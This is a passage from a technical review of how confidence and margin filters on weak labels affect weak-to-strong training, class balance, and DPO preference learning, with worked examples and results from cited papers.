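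*AdaMatch* (Berthelot, Roelofs and colleagues, 2021) extends the method to unlabeled images from a different source than the gold-labeled ones. It aligns the predictions with the model's average output on the gold-labeled images, because an inaccurate model may be unable to match the true mix. It also multiplies a preset threshold of 0.9 by the model's mean top probability on those images, so a mean of 0.8 gives a cut-off of 0.72. Berthelot and colleagues warn that performance may degrade as the class mixes of the two sources diverge, though they found that alignment helped significantly in practice.

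A developer could align the weak labels once, before training, by using the supervisor's average prediction over the pool as p̃(y). This requires the supervisor's probabilities and an estimate of the true class mix. The gold labels used to finetune the supervisor could provide that estimate, but it would be reliable only if the pool has the same mix.

### Class-rebalancing self-training

CReST, the method of Wei and colleagues, retrains a model in several rounds and adds more pseudo-labels for rare classes than for common ones. With L classes sorted from most to least common and N_l gold labels in class l, the share of pseudo-labels it adds from class l is

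μ_l = (N_{L+1−l} / N_1)^α

and it picks the most confident ones in each class. With ten classes, a 100:1 imbalance and α = 1/3, it adds every pseudo-label for the rarest class and 22% of those for the most common. A variant, CReST+, also aligns predictions with a smoothed mix, in which each class share is raised to a power t and the results rescaled. Over the rounds, t falls from 1 to 0.5. At t = 0.5, an 80/20 target becomes 67/33.

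The table shows percent accuracy on a balanced CIFAR-10 test set, averaged over five choices of gold labels. The training data had 10% gold labels.

| Method | 50:1 imbalance | 100:1 | 200:1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FixMatch | 80.1 | 67.3 | 59.7 |
| Higher loss weights for rare classes | 80.2 | 67.6 | 60.8 |
| Repeated sampling of rare classes | 80.2 | 69.6 | 60.9 |
| Distribution alignment | 80.2 | 69.7 | 62.0 |
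| Alignment with a smoothed mix (t = 0.5) | 82.4 | 73.6 | 63.7 |
| Logit adjustment | 83.2 | 70.4 | 62.4 |
| CReST | 83.2 | 74.8 | 63.4 |
| CReST+ | 84.2 | 78.1 | 67.7 |
| CReST+ with logit adjustment | 85.6 | 81.2 | 71.9 |

In a separate run at 100:1, CReST+ raised accuracy on the rarest class from 7.2% to 70.8% and lowered it on the most common from 98.7% to 93.8%. Adding all the pseudo-labels in every round, without rebalancing, brought no improvement.

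Too much rebalancing also hurt accuracy. With α = 1, accuracy on the rarest class rose from 55.0% to 71.1% after the tenth round, but seven of the other nine classes got much worse and balanced accuracy fell by 3.0 points. These tests also favor a balanced student. If a developer cares about overall accuracy on questions with an 80/20 mix, a student trained toward 50/50 can do worse than one trained on the original mix.

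CReST relies on the model predicting rare classes seldom but accurately. If a weak supervisor instead predicts a rare class too often, and is often wrong when it does, CReST would add the least accurate labels at the highest rate.

### Logit adjustment

Logit adjustment leaves the labels alone and corrects the student. Menon, Jayasumana and colleagues (2020), in *Long-Tail Learning via Logit Adjustment*, subtract an offset from the trained model's score f_k(x) for each class and choose the class with the highest result:

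f_k(x) − τ ln π_k

π_k is the share of class k in the training labels, and τ is a setting that compensates for poor calibration. With τ = 1 and accurate probabilities, this rule gives the best possible balanced accuracy. Menon and colleagues also put the offset into the training loss, which replaces each f_k with f_k + τ ln π_k during training and leaves the model's scores unadjusted afterwards.

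To restore the mix that existed before filtering, a developer can subtract ln c_k instead. In the 80/20 example, the offsets are ln 0.7 and ln 0.3, which cancel the shift of 0.85. The developer can compute the coverages c_k without gold labels by counting the weak labels in each class before and after filtering. This reverses the threshold's effect on the mix but does not correct the supervisor's own skew.

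The correction is only approximate because, as *Long-Tail Learning with Foundation Model* (2023) points out, logit adjustment assumes that the inputs within each class are distributed the same way in training and testing. A confidence filter breaks this assumption by keeping the easier inputs. The student may also not have learned the class shares in its training data exactly, so *Prior2Posterior* (2024) replaces the counted shares with the model's average prediction. This raised the accuracy of 12 existing models by 0.2 to 1.7 points on two image datasets with very unequal classes.

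With two classes, the effect of the offset in the loss should fade as a network fits its training labels, as the effect of class weights can. Once the network fits a label well, the adjusted loss with τ = 1 is close to (π_other/π_label) × e^(−m), where m is the log-odds of the label. This is the same as multiplying the loss by a weight. Menon and colleagues nevertheless present the offset as an improvement on class weights.

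Combining two corrections for class imbalance can overcorrect. *How Re-sampling Helps for Long-Tail Learning?* (2023) tested its image-augmentation method on a version of CIFAR-100 with a 100:1 imbalance. The method reached 45.8% accuracy with balanced sampling, 47.2% with logit adjustment and 45.0% with both. Compared with logit adjustment alone, using both raised accuracy on the rarest classes from 26.1% to 31.4% but lowered it on the most common classes from 62.4% to 48.7%.

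### The batch median

The auxiliary confidence loss of Burns and colleagues labels the top-scoring half of each batch "yes" and the rest "no". They say this balancing is practical only with few classes, and they advise computing the right share from the weak labels when classes are unbalanced or there are more than two. In their experiments, other losses that reward confident predictions gave negative results when the training data was highly imbalanced or when they left out the balancing step.

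If 80% of a batch should be "yes", the median rule wrongly labels 30% of the batch "no", even if the student ranks the questions perfectly. At the full weight of 0.75, the student then trains toward at most a 25% chance of "yes" on those questions, whatever the weak label. Setting the threshold to match the supervisor's share of "yes" answers helps only if that share is accurate. A supervisor that answers "yes" two thirds of the time on balanced questions would still cause errors on a sixth of them.

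Small batches cause errors even when the assumed mix is correct. The language tasks used batches of 32, and a random batch from a balanced dataset rarely has exactly 16 of each answer. The count differs from 16 by about 2.2 on average, so even if a student ranked the questions perfectly, the median rule would give about 7% of them the wrong target.

### Groups within a class

A threshold can also change the balance between groups that have the same answer but differ in some other way. *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (Jones, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) studies classifiers that answer only when their confidence passes a threshold. Accuracy on the answered questions corresponds to purity, so the results also apply to filtered weak labels.

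One study used five datasets in which models rely on a misleading cue, such as the background of a bird photograph, and do badly on the group where that cue is wrong. Average accuracy rose on all five datasets as coverage fell. On CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs labeled by hair color, the worst group's accuracy fell. On MultiNLI, which asks whether one sentence follows from another, lowering coverage from 100% to 50% raised the worst group's accuracy from 65% to 75% and the second-worst group's from 77% to 95%. On the other three datasets, the worst group's accuracy rose at some coverages and fell at others.

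Their theory uses the margin, which is the model's confidence when it is right and the negative of its confidence when it is wrong. If a group's margins follow a bell curve, or one of many other symmetric distributions, a higher confidence threshold raises the group's accuracy when that accuracy starts above 50% and lowers it when it starts below.

Suppose margins follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 in each of two groups, with a mean of 1 in the large group and −0.25 in the small group. Raising the confidence threshold from 0 to 1 increases the large group's accuracy from 84% to 96% but lowers the small group's from 40% to 32%. The higher threshold keeps 52% of the large group's labels and 33% of the small group's. If the small group made up 20% of the pool, it would make up about 14% of the kept labels.

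Jones and colleagues also compared each classifier with a reference that had the same number of right and wrong answers, spread across groups at random. The real classifiers did substantially worse than the reference on the worst group. Training to minimize the loss on the worst group largely fixed this, and accuracy then rose in every group as coverage fell. However, this method requires a group label for each training example.

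In weak-to-strong training, a change in the balance of groups can hurt the student even without a filter. Liu, Dong and Lei (2025), in *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?*, analyze a regression model in which a minority group's share of the supervisor's gold-labeled data can differ from its share of the student's pool. If the shares are equal, the student always outperforms its supervisor given enough weak labels. If they differ, it may not, even with unlimited labels, and its advantage tends to shrink as the square of the difference grows. Experiments on image classification supported the theory.

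A filter that removes more of the minority group can therefore create a mismatch where there was none, for example by reducing that group's share from 20% to 10%. It could also reduce a mismatch if the pool started with too many minority examples. The theory doesn't cover filtering directly, because it assumes the pool is a random sample within each group.

Liu and colleagues nevertheless use a confidence filter as their remedy. After ordinary weak-to-strong training, they retrain the student with generalized cross-entropy on the examples it is most confident about. The method needs no group labels, and they report consistent and substantial gains over naive training across ten pairs of models. In their theory, the student's representation depends less on the group than the supervisor's does, so the student's confidence may be a better guide to which examples to keep.

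## Random errors and systematic errors of the supervisor

Most filters rank weak labels by the supervisor's confidence, while Liu and colleagues rank them by the student's. Which ranking works better depends on whether the supervisor's errors are random or systematic. Random errors, such as a slip of the hand, can't be predicted from the input. Systematic errors follow a pattern in the input, so a student can learn the pattern and repeat the mistakes on new questions.

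When the supervisor is a model, whether an error is random or systematic depends on the student. Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan (2024), in *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, point out that no outside process corrupts a model's labels. Each label is a fixed function of the input, so in principle every mistake is predictable. In practice, a mistake is systematic for a student that can predict it, given the features it represents and the amount of data it has, and random for a student that can't.

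### Borderline cases

Suppose the student sorts questions into groups that it can tell apart. With enough data, a student trained on yes-or-no labels learns how often each label occurs in each group, so its preferred answer is wrong only in groups where most of the labels are wrong. If 30% of a group's labels are wrong, the errors slow learning but don't change the answer the student ends up preferring, whereas if 70% are wrong, it learns the wrong answer.

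A judge that favors long answers might be wrong on only 15% of all comparisons but on 70% of those where the worse answer is much longer. These errors are systematic, and because length is easy to detect, the student learns to prefer the long answer in those comparisons.

If a supervisor guesses on hard questions, its errors are harder to classify as random or systematic. They cluster on hard questions, and Burns and colleagues describe doing badly on hard examples and well on easy ones as a natural type of systematic error. But if each guess is a coin flip, the mistakes are predictable only in where they occur, so the student has no consistent wrong answer to copy. This still harms the student, which learns to be unsure about hard questions. A supervisor that answers "yes" whenever it is unsure does more harm, because the student can learn that rule and answer "yes" to every hard question,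 including those whose answer is "no".

Asking the supervisor the same question again does not distinguish random errors from systematic ones. An odd phrase in a question may cause the same wrong answer every time, but the error is still random for the student if it learns no pattern in which phrases do this.

### What a confidence filter assumes

The case for filtering by the supervisor's confidence has two main premises:

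1. The supervisor is less confident in its wrong labels than in its correct ones.
2. The student would copy the wrong labels if they stayed in the training set.

If both premises are true, a confidence threshold removes mistakes that the student would otherwise have learned, and this can outweigh the loss of data. Random and systematic errors affect the premises differently.

| Supervisor's error | Low confidence? | Would the student copy it? | Effect of the filter |
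|---|---|---|---|
| Coin flips on hard questions | Usually | No | Removes errors that more data would have averaged out |
| "Yes" whenever unsure | Usually | Yes | Works as intended |
| Preference for long answers | Often not | Yes | Keeps the errors and raises their share |
| Odd phrases with no learnable pattern | Not always | No | Makes little difference |

Random errors therefore tend to violate the second premise, and systematic errors the first. The filter works as intended only in the second row, where the errors are learnable and low in confidence.

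In a hypothetical pool of 10,000 labels, 2,000 have random errors and 500 have systematic errors. The less confident half contains 1,800 of the random errors, and the more confident half contains all the systematic ones. If a developer keeps only the more confident half, the number of random errors falls from 2,000 to 200, but the share of labels with systematic errors doubles from 5% to 10%.

| | Full pool | More confident half |
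|---|---|---|
| Labels | 10,000 | 5,000 |
| Random errors | 2,000 (20%) | 200 (4%) |
| Systematic errors | 500 (5%) | 500 (10%) |
| Total error rate | 25% | 14% |

A developer who checked purity on a gold-labeled sample would see filtering raise it from 75% to 86%, but with plenty of data this gain would not make the student more accurate on questions like those in the original pool. A student trained on either pool would average out the random errors and copy the systematic ones, so it would be wrong on about 5% of those questions.

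Filtering still has some value when data is limited. If we ignore the 500 systematic errors, the (1 − 2e)² formula implies that the full pool is equivalent to about 3,180 clean labels and the filtered pool to about 3,740, a gain of 17%. But filtering also doubles the share of systematic errors in the training data.

A filter can also turn errors that would have averaged out into errors that the student learns. Suppose a judge is wrong on 500 of the 1,200 comparisons in which the worse answer is longer. Most of the labels in this group are correct, so a student with enough data would learn the right preference. But if the judge is biased toward longer answers, it will be less confident when it picks the shorter one. It might be confident in all 500 wrong labels but in only 300 of the 700 correct ones. After filtering, 500 of the 800 remaining labels are wrong, and the student learns to prefer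 the longer answer in these comparisons.

Filtering by confidence can leave systematic errors in the data even when the scores are well calibrated, because the 5% of wrong labels among those scored 0.95 could all come from one learnable mistake. Burns and colleagues found that their weak labels were typically well calibrated, so wrong labels tended to have lower scores, yet filtering helped only when the labels were very inaccurate. This may be because filtering left less training data, but it could also be because filtering mostly removed errors that the student would not have copied.

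### When a student corrects its supervisor

In Lang and colleagues' theory, a student corrects its supervisor's mistakes when it cannot fit them without making additional mistakes elsewhere.

Their example is a supervisor that labels film reviews containing "incredible" as positive and those containing "horrible" as negative, and leaves the rest unlabeled. A student that only counts words can put all its weight on those two words. It then reproduces every label, including the wrong ones, and can only guess on the unlabeled reviews. A student that represents the meaning of whole reviews has more trouble copying the rule. If it labels a glowing review negative because the villain is "horrible", it will probably also mislabel similar glowing reviews whose labels are correct, which raises its training loss.

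To state this formally, take all the labeled examples with the same true answer. Let G be the correctly labeled ones and B the mislabeled ones, and let α be the share in B, which must be below one half. Every example x has a set of neighbors N(x), such as its paraphrases, and N(U) contains the neighbors of all the examples in a set U. The expansion condition, with constants c and q, is

P(N(U) | B) > c × P(U | G) whenever P(U | G) > q

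P(U | G) is the share of G that lies in U, and P(N(U) | B) is the share of B that neighbors something in U. If U contains a large enough share of the correctly labeled examples, the share of mislabeled examples that neighbor it must exceed c times that share. With c = 0.8, for instance, a set containing half of the correctly labeled examples must neighbor more than 40% of the mislabeled ones. The condition only needs to hold for sets that some possible student answers correctly while giving the same answer to all their neighbors.

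The benefit follows in two steps. Suppose a student is right on a share u of G and its answers there do not change between neighbors. By the condition, more than a share cu of B neighbors these examples, so the student gives those mislabeled examples the same answer, which is correct. Its error rate is therefore at most

1 − u(1 − α + αc)

If the supervisor is wrong on 20% of the examples and u is 0.95, the limit on the student's error is 7.9% for c = 0.85 and 22.1% for c = 0.1. The student is therefore sure to beat its supervisor only in the first case.

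A developer cannot observe u without gold labels, so Lang and colleagues prove a limit that uses the weak labels instead:

student's error ≤ w + α(1 − 3c/2) + r × 2α/(1 − 2α)

Here w is the share of weak labels that the student contradicts, and r is the share of examples whose neighbors do not all get the same answer from the student. The limit applies if q is small enough and the student fits the weak labels reasonably well. Without expansion (c = 0) and with r = 0, the limit is w + α, which holds for any student. A larger c lowers the limit. A student that copied every label would have w = 0, but if c is large, its answers would have to change between many neighbors, so r would be high. Lang and colleagues also prove a version for students that give most neighbors, rather than all, the same answer, which describes a trained network more realistically.

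They tested the theory on IMDb film reviews. The supervisor was a rule that labeled a review by which of the two words occurred more often in it. The student was a linear classifier on top of SentenceBERT, a pretrained network that turns text into vectors. A paraphrasing model and GPT-4 generated the neighbors. The table covers the reviews that the rule labeled, and the student's figures are the worst of five training runs.

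| True answer | Measured c | Supervisor's error | Labels the student contradicts | Theoretical limit | Student's error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negative | 0.85 | 11% | 12% | 5% | 4% |
| Positive | 0.50 | 33% | 29% | 37% | 35% |

As the theory suggested, the student corrected most of the supervisor's mistakes on negative reviews but made no net improvement on positive ones. Overall accuracy on the dataset would not have shown this difference.

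The theory also covers unlabeled examples, which correspond to those a confidence filter drops. If these examples have enough neighbors among both the correctly labeled and the mislabeled examples, the student's error on them is also bounded. On the unlabeled reviews, the student was wrong on 16% of the negative ones and 29% of the positive ones, below the theoretical upper bounds of 37% and 33%. The student therefore generalized to reviews it had not trained on, which developers rely on when they filter.

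A filter can lower both α and c. Suppose that in the invented pool each random error has correctly labeled neighbors, while the systematic errors neighbor only one another. Before filtering, 2,000 of the 2,500 wrong labels (80%) have correctly labeled neighbors. After filtering, only 200 of 700 (29%) do, so c is at most 29%. The filtered pool has fewer errors, but the student can correct a much smaller share of them.

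The evidence for the theory comes from only one dataset and one kind of student. Lang and colleagues say that their search for the worst case is a heuristic, so the true c may be lower than the measured one. Measuring c also requires gold labels to identify the mislabeled examples.

### Tests with simulated errors

Burns and colleagues tested how the type of error affects the student by creating errors artificially. In one experiment, they ran SciQ science questions through a medium-sized model from the GPT-4 family and trained linear classifiers on its internal features. Each supervisor used only some of the features and the student used all of them, so the student could reproduce any supervisor exactly. The supervisors trained on 10,000 gold-labeled questions and labeled 13,000 others.

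The students gained little over these supervisors. The students agreed with the weak labels far more often than the labels were right, so they were copying mistakes. The team then replaced the supervisors' labels with gold labels, and flipped enough of them at random to match the supervisors' accuracy. Students trained on these labels were much more accurate than the labels.

A third version combined both kinds of error by adding random errors to the labels of a supervisor that used 300 features. The student recovered to roughly the accuracy of the original supervisor, but no further. It averaged out the random errors and kept the systematic ones, as the student in the invented example would.

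Burns and colleagues also created errors on the language tasks. They started from gold labels and flipped as many as a real weak supervisor would get wrong, choosing them in different ways:

- at random
- the longest prompts, or the shortest
- the questions on which the strong ceiling model was least confident
- the questions on which it was most confidently correct

All these sets of labels were as accurate as the real supervisor's, but the PGR varied widely between them. When the wrong labels were all on the longest prompts, students began to fit them much sooner than they fitted a real supervisor's mistakes, since every label in an easily recognized group was wrong. With random errors, students often kept improving throughout training. Burns and colleagues caution that random errors make weak-to-strong training look good but are very unlike the errors people would make when supervising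 a superhuman model.

Their most extreme test wrote the supervisor's answer into each prompt, which made every mistake easy to copy. The auxiliary confidence loss did little better there than naive training. Its average PGR was 0.046, compared with about 0.8 on the original tasks, although it still gave useful gains on several tasks.

None of these experiments applied a confidence filter. In the last one, a filter could hardly have helped, because every question it kept would still have included the supervisor's answer.

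### Errors that come from a misleading cue

Liu and colleagues study systematic errors that come from a misleading cue, such as the pasture behind most cows and the desert behind most camels. Exceptions, such as a cow in a desert, make up the minority group.

In their regression model, the supervisor and the student represent the animal equally well but represent the background differently. The supervisor mixes it with the animal in more ways, and it therefore needs more data to learn the task. Let η be the share of the minority group in the supervisor's gold labels, in the student's pool or in the test. If the student shares none of the supervisor's background features and the pool is very large, the two errors are proportional to

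supervisor: d + m(η_test − η_gold)²

student: 1 + m(η_pool − η_gold)²

The number d, which is at least 2, grows with the number of background features that the supervisor uses, and m measures how far apart the two groups are in those features. The student reduces d to 1 because it does not represent the features in which the supervisor made mistakes, so it cannot copy those mistakes. Correction happens for the same reason in the expansion theory. If the student shares some of the features, it inherits part of the error.

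The second term depends on the choice of pool. If the minority share is 0.4 in the gold labels, 0.1 in the pool and 0.5 in the test data, the supervisor's error is d + 0.01m and the student's is 1 + 0.09m. The student then does worse than its supervisor when m exceeds 12.5(d − 1), no matter how many weak labels it has. If the pool's minority share were 0.4, the student would always do better than its supervisor.

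The experiments used five pretrained image models, forming ten supervisor-student pairs, and trained only a final classification layer on each model. When the supervisor's gold labels were balanced, adding minority examples to the unlabeled pool increased the student's gain over its supervisor. When the gold labels were skewed, balancing the pool reduced that gain, so in this setting a balanced pool was not a safe default for a developer who can choose the unlabeled data.

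As a remedy, Liu and colleagues retrain the student on its most confident examples with generalized cross-entropy, keeping the supervisor's labels. They tested two mismatches on each dataset: balanced gold labels with a skewed pool, and skewed gold labels with a balanced pool. The gains below are relative to the accuracy of ordinary weak-to-strong training, so a 7% gain on an accuracy of 80% is 5.6 percentage points.

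| Dataset | Task | Misleading cue | Minority share in skewed data | Mean gain, all images | Mean gain, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Land bird or water bird | Background | 5% | 7.0% | 21.1% |
| BFFHQ | Young or old | Gender | 0.5% | 4.3% | 3.8% |
| BG-COCO | Cat or dog | Indoor or outdoor scene | 5% | 7.5% | 7.7% |
| ImageNet-9 | Nine kinds of object | Background | 0% | 11.7% | not defined |

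Some pairs of models had no stable order of strength on some datasets, and excluding these cases left 70 comparisons. Retraining raised average accuracy in 67 of them. It fell in the other three, which all involved MAE, one of the five image models, and used skewed gold labels with a balanced pool.

Both parts of the method improved average accuracy. Retraining on the whole pool instead of only the confident part lowered it by 2.7 to 5.1 points, and using ordinary cross-entropy lowered it by 0.5 to 3.5 points.

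The theory explains only some of this. When the gold labels were skewed and the pool was balanced, the student's confident examples included fewer minority-group examples, which brought the pool closer to the gold labels. When the gold labels were balanced and the pool was skewed, removing minority examples would increase the mismatch, yet retraining still helped. Liu and colleagues suggest that confident examples are those whose relevant features are all clear, so the student does not have to rely on a single cue.

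The results come from image classifiers with fixed features, so they may not carry over to fully finetuned language models. When the team needed validation data, they took a fifth of the balanced, gold-labeled test set. A developer without gold labels would need another way to choose the size of the confident subset and the loss setting.

### Why the student's confidence may help, and when it fails

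A supervisor's confidence often depends on the same features as its mistakes. If a judge favors length, making a wrong answer longer can make the judge more likely to choose it and more confident in that choice. The student's confidence comes from a different representation, in which length may matter less. If the student hasn't learned the mistake, it will be unsure about the example or confident in the other answer.

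Liu and colleagues' method handles both outcomes. Selection removes the examples on which the student is unsure. If the student is confident in another answer, the example stays, but generalized cross-entropy gives it almost no weight because the student assigns the weak label a probability near zero.

In the invented pool, suppose the student is highly confident on all 500 questions where the supervisor makes systematic errors. If the student has copied 100 of these errors, only those 100 keep their full influence in retraining. They make up 2% of a selected set of 5,000, compared with 10% when the supervisor's confidence was the filter. If the student has copied 450, they make up 9%, and the method has gained almost nothing.

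The student's confidence is therefore useful only while the student has not learned the supervisor's mistakes. It should fail when the mistakes are easy to learn, as with the wrong labels on the longest prompts, and get worse as training continues and the student fits more of them. It should also fail when the student already shares the mistake from pretraining, because it then agrees confidently with the wrong label before it has seen any weak labels. Both risks are greater when the supervisor is a person, because a language model may already have learned typical human mistakes from its pretraining text.

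## Filtering an AI judge's preferences by margin

Most of the weak labels discussed so far were for questions with one correct answer. Developers also train chat models on open-ended requests, which have many acceptable replies, and for these they use preference labels. A preference label records which of two responses to a prompt is better.

An AI judge can supply the labels in two ways. A developer can show a chat model the prompt and both responses and ask which is better. For example, in *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) instruct GPT-4 to disregard the length and order of the responses. A developer can also use a reward model, a language model with an added output layer that gives each response a single score, and label the higher-scoring response "better".

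Preference labels train a chat model by one of two routes. The older route also starts with a reward model. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a standard account of paired comparisons, the chance that response A beats response B depends on the difference between their scores:

P(A beats B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

Training the reward model means minimizing −ln σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)) over all pairs. Reinforcement learning then trains the policy, the chat model itself, to write responses that the reward model scores highly.

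Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the reward model. It compares the policy with a reference, usually a copy of the policy from before preference training. The implicit reward of a response is the logarithm of the policy's probability for it divided by the reference's probability. If d is the implicit reward of the chosen response minus that of the rejected one, the loss is

loss = −ln σ(βd)

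A larger β keeps the policy closer to the reference.

### Measuring the margin

The margin is how strongly the judge prefers one response to the other. One measure is the probability the judge assigns to the response it prefers, where 0.5 means a tie. The order of the responses can sway a prompted judge, so a careful developer asks twice, swapping the order, and averages the results. Suppose the judge gives response A a probability of 0.8 when A comes first and 0.4 when it comes second. The average is 0.6, a weak preference for A. Asking only once would have produced a firm preference for A or a weak one for B, depending on the order.

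A reward model's margin is the difference between its scores for the two responses. Score scales differ between reward models, so a difference of 2 may be large for one and small for another. A third measure is agreement, the share of judges, or of one judge's repeated answers, that favor the same response.

### Why drop small margins, and why keep them

If the Bradley–Terry model holds and the scores are calibrated, the margin gives the chance that a label is correct. The last column uses the (1 − 2e)² formula for random errors.

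| Score difference | Chance that the label is correct | Worth in clean labels |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 62% | 0.06 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.21 |
| 2 | 88% | 0.58 |
| 4 | 98% | 0.93 |

It takes about 17 pairs with a margin of 0.5 to match one clean label, so dropping them should cost little.

One main objection to keeping only large-margin pairs is that close pairs hold the fine distinctions. A policy trained only on large margins may learn to avoid gross faults that it already avoids. *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap* (2025) selects the pairs with the smallest differences in implicit reward because they produce the largest gradients. With 10% of the data, this method beat five other selection methods and matched training on the full set. *Principled Data Selection for Alignment* (2025) takes the opposite side, and its subtitle warns of "the hidden risks of difficult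 examples".

The second objection is that a large margin may reflect length or style instead of quality, in which case the filter keeps the judge's systematic errors.

Much of the disagreement over whether to keep close pairs depends on how well the judge can tell the two responses apart. A strong judge's small-margin labels may be mostly right and worth keeping, while a weak judge's labels on the same pairs may be little better than chance. The policy's margin can also be small where the judge's is large. Such pairs are ideal for training, and a filter on the judge's margin keeps them.

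### How a wrong label moves the policy

The DPO loss pushes d upward with a force of

push = β(1 − σ(βd))

At the start of training, the policy equals the reference, so d is 0 and every pair gets the same push, β/2. The formula doesn't include the judge's margin, so a label the judge gave with 51% confidence counts as much as one it gave with 99%.

As training goes on, wrong labels come to push the policy harder than correct ones. If the policy learns from other pairs to prefer the response that a wrong label rejects, d becomes negative for that pair and the push grows toward β. For correct labels, d is positive and the push fades. The push is more than seven times as strong at βd = −2 as at βd = 2. The gradient argument for close pairs has the same weakness, since the largest gradients come from pairs where the policy's preference contradicts the label, and many of those labels may be wrong.

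Label smoothing limits the damage. *Efficient Safety Alignment of Large Language Models* (2025) gives the formula, which it credits to Mitchell (2023):

loss = (1 − ε) × (loss on the pair) + ε × (loss on the pair with the responses swapped)

push = β(1 − ε − σ(βd))

The table shows the push as a multiple of β. The last column uses a soft label of 0.6, which is the same as setting ε to 0.4 for that pair.

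| βd | Hard label | Smoothing, ε = 0.1 | Soft label of 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0.88 | 0.78 | 0.48 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 0.12 | 0.02 | −0.28 |
| 4 | 0.02 | −0.08 | −0.38 |

Smoothing weakens the push only slightly at first, but with ε = 0.1 the push reaches zero at βd = 2.2, whereas with a hard label it never reaches zero. *Efficient Safety Alignment* replaces the fixed ε with a value for each pair that depends on the difference between reward scores. This protects the policy from doubtful labels but hardly at all from confident mistakes. If the judge gives the wrong response a 0.95 probability of being better, the push at βd = −2 is 0.83β, compared with 0.88β for a hard label.

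*When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) therefore uses a logistic regression to estimate the chance that each pair's label is reversed, based on the average length of the responses and the difference in their lengths as well as the reward margin. After a warm-up, training alternates between updating this predictor and updating the policy.

### Margins that contradict the label

Wang and colleagues measured margins on HH-RLHF, a public Anthropic dataset of about 170,000 human comparisons of chat responses. These labels are noisy. Anthropic's researchers agreed with their crowd workers only about 63% of the time.

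The team trained ten reward models on the same data in different random orders, all starting from Llama 2 7B. A pair's preference strength is the average, over the ten models, of the chosen response's score minus the rejected one's. One pair with a strength of 9.16 consists of a refusal to reveal a singer's home address and a reply that provides one. Another, with a strength near zero, consists of two similar follow-up questions about a running routine. About a quarter of the training pairs had a negative strength, so the models on average scored the rejected response higher even after training on the human labels.

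To check the measure, the team sorted held-out pairs by strength into groups of 500 and asked GPT-4 to label them. GPT-4 agreed with 95.6% of the human labels in the strongest group, 54.4% where strength was near zero and 16.4% in the lowest group. This suggests that the human labels near zero were close to random and those in the lowest group were mostly reversed.

The next test trained a new reward model on each tenth of the data, so every model had the same number of pairs. Models trained on the two tenths with the lowest strength did worse than guessing. Those trained on the next two were about 50% accurate, and those trained on the remaining six learned the task well. Flipping the labels in the lowest two tenths improved the models trained on them. A filter would have discarded these pairs, even though a strongly negative margin indicates which response is probably better.

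The strongest tenth did not give the best model. Its training loss fell quickly to zero while its loss on held-out pairs rose, and Wang and colleagues conclude that the model was learning surface patterns. Label smoothing helped here, especially together with an adaptive margin, a term meant to demand a larger score difference for stronger preferences. (The printed loss subtracts this term outside the logarithm, where it could not affect training, so the experiments presumably subtracted it from the score difference.)

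On the full dataset, the result depended on who labeled the test pairs. Reward models trained on the uncorrected labels did better on the original human-labeled validation set. Models trained with flipped or smoothed labels did better overall on pairs that GPT-4 relabeled and on pairs where GPT-4 and the human agreed. A developer with only the original labels would have concluded that the correction did harm. In GPT-4's evaluation, policies trained against the corrected reward models also gave clearly better responses to harmful prompts, but the gain on ordinary requests was smaller.

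The ten models share their training data, so any mistake that most annotators make would get a high preference strength. The method finds labels that contradict the general pattern but can't find errors in the pattern itself.

### Filtering under simulated noise

In human data nobody knows exactly which labels are wrong, so Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024), in *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, created the errors themselves. A reward model with 11 billion parameters defined the gold preferences. A policy with 770 million parameters wrote pairs of summaries and chat replies, and the team corrupted the gold labels in one of three ways:

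- Random noise flips every label with the same probability.
- Stochastic noise makes a flip more likely when the two scores are close.
- Gaussian noise adds a random error to each score before comparing them.

They then trained the policy with DPO and measured its win rate, the share of prompts on which its response outscored the original policy's.

Below 30% noise, adding ten percentage points of noise lowered the win rate by less than ten points. Above 40%, the same increase lowered it by 20 to 30 points. Training still helped a little when 45% of the labels were wrong. Neither a larger β nor more dropout made up for the noise.

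Gao and colleagues converted the difference between gold scores into a probability with the Bradley–Terry formula and kept only the pairs above a threshold. A threshold of 0.8 removed more than half the pairs, yet it improved the win rate on both tasks and at every noise rate when the noise was stochastic or Gaussian. It did not help against random noise, which is unrelated to the margin. A threshold of 0.99 left too little data and made results worse in every case. The dropped pairs were not replaced, so the gains already account for the lost data.

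That makes the gains surprisingly large. Under the (1 − 2e)² formula, the full pool with 10% noise is worth as much as a clean pool 64% of its size. A filtered pool less than half as large would be worth less than 50%, even if every label were correct. Large-margin pairs must therefore have taught the policy more than other correct pairs, probably because the difference between their responses is easier to learn.

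The design favors the filter, however, because the margins came from the gold reward model. (Those margins must not have depended on which response the label favored, since otherwise any threshold above 0.5 would have removed every wrong label, including the random ones.) A developer has only the judge's own margins, which contain the same errors as its labels. When Gaussian noise reverses a preference, the judge's margin for the wrong response can be large.

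### Large, small and negative margins compared

Deng, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *Less is More*, took margins from two models that a developer could use in practice. The external margin is the difference in scores from an 8-billion-parameter reward model that ranked best of its size on a public leaderboard. The implicit margin comes from a 3-billion-parameter Llama model trained with DPO on 2,000 random pairs.

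In their theory, label noise matters even if it leaves the preferred answer unchanged, because it shrinks the fitted score difference. Suppose response A is better with a probability of 0.9, which corresponds to a score difference of 2.2. If 20% of the labels are flipped, A wins only 74% of the recorded comparisons, and the fitted difference falls to about 1.05. Selecting pairs with large margins inflates the difference, because it favors pairs in which the noise happened to support the label. The two biases partly offset each other, but they don't necessarily cancel.

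The first experiment selected 2,000 pairs by each rule and trained a 3-billion-parameter policy on each set. The table shows win rates in percent, as judged by GPT-4. TL;DR contains summaries of Reddit posts, and the other two datasets contain chat responses.

| Pairs selected | TL;DR | HH-RLHF | UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 46.50 | 84.25 | 82.86 |
| Largest external margins | 66.25 | 82.25 | 91.18 |
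| External margins near zero | 42.00 | 76.50 | 73.29 |
| Most negative external margins | 22.00 | 69.75 | 25.84 |
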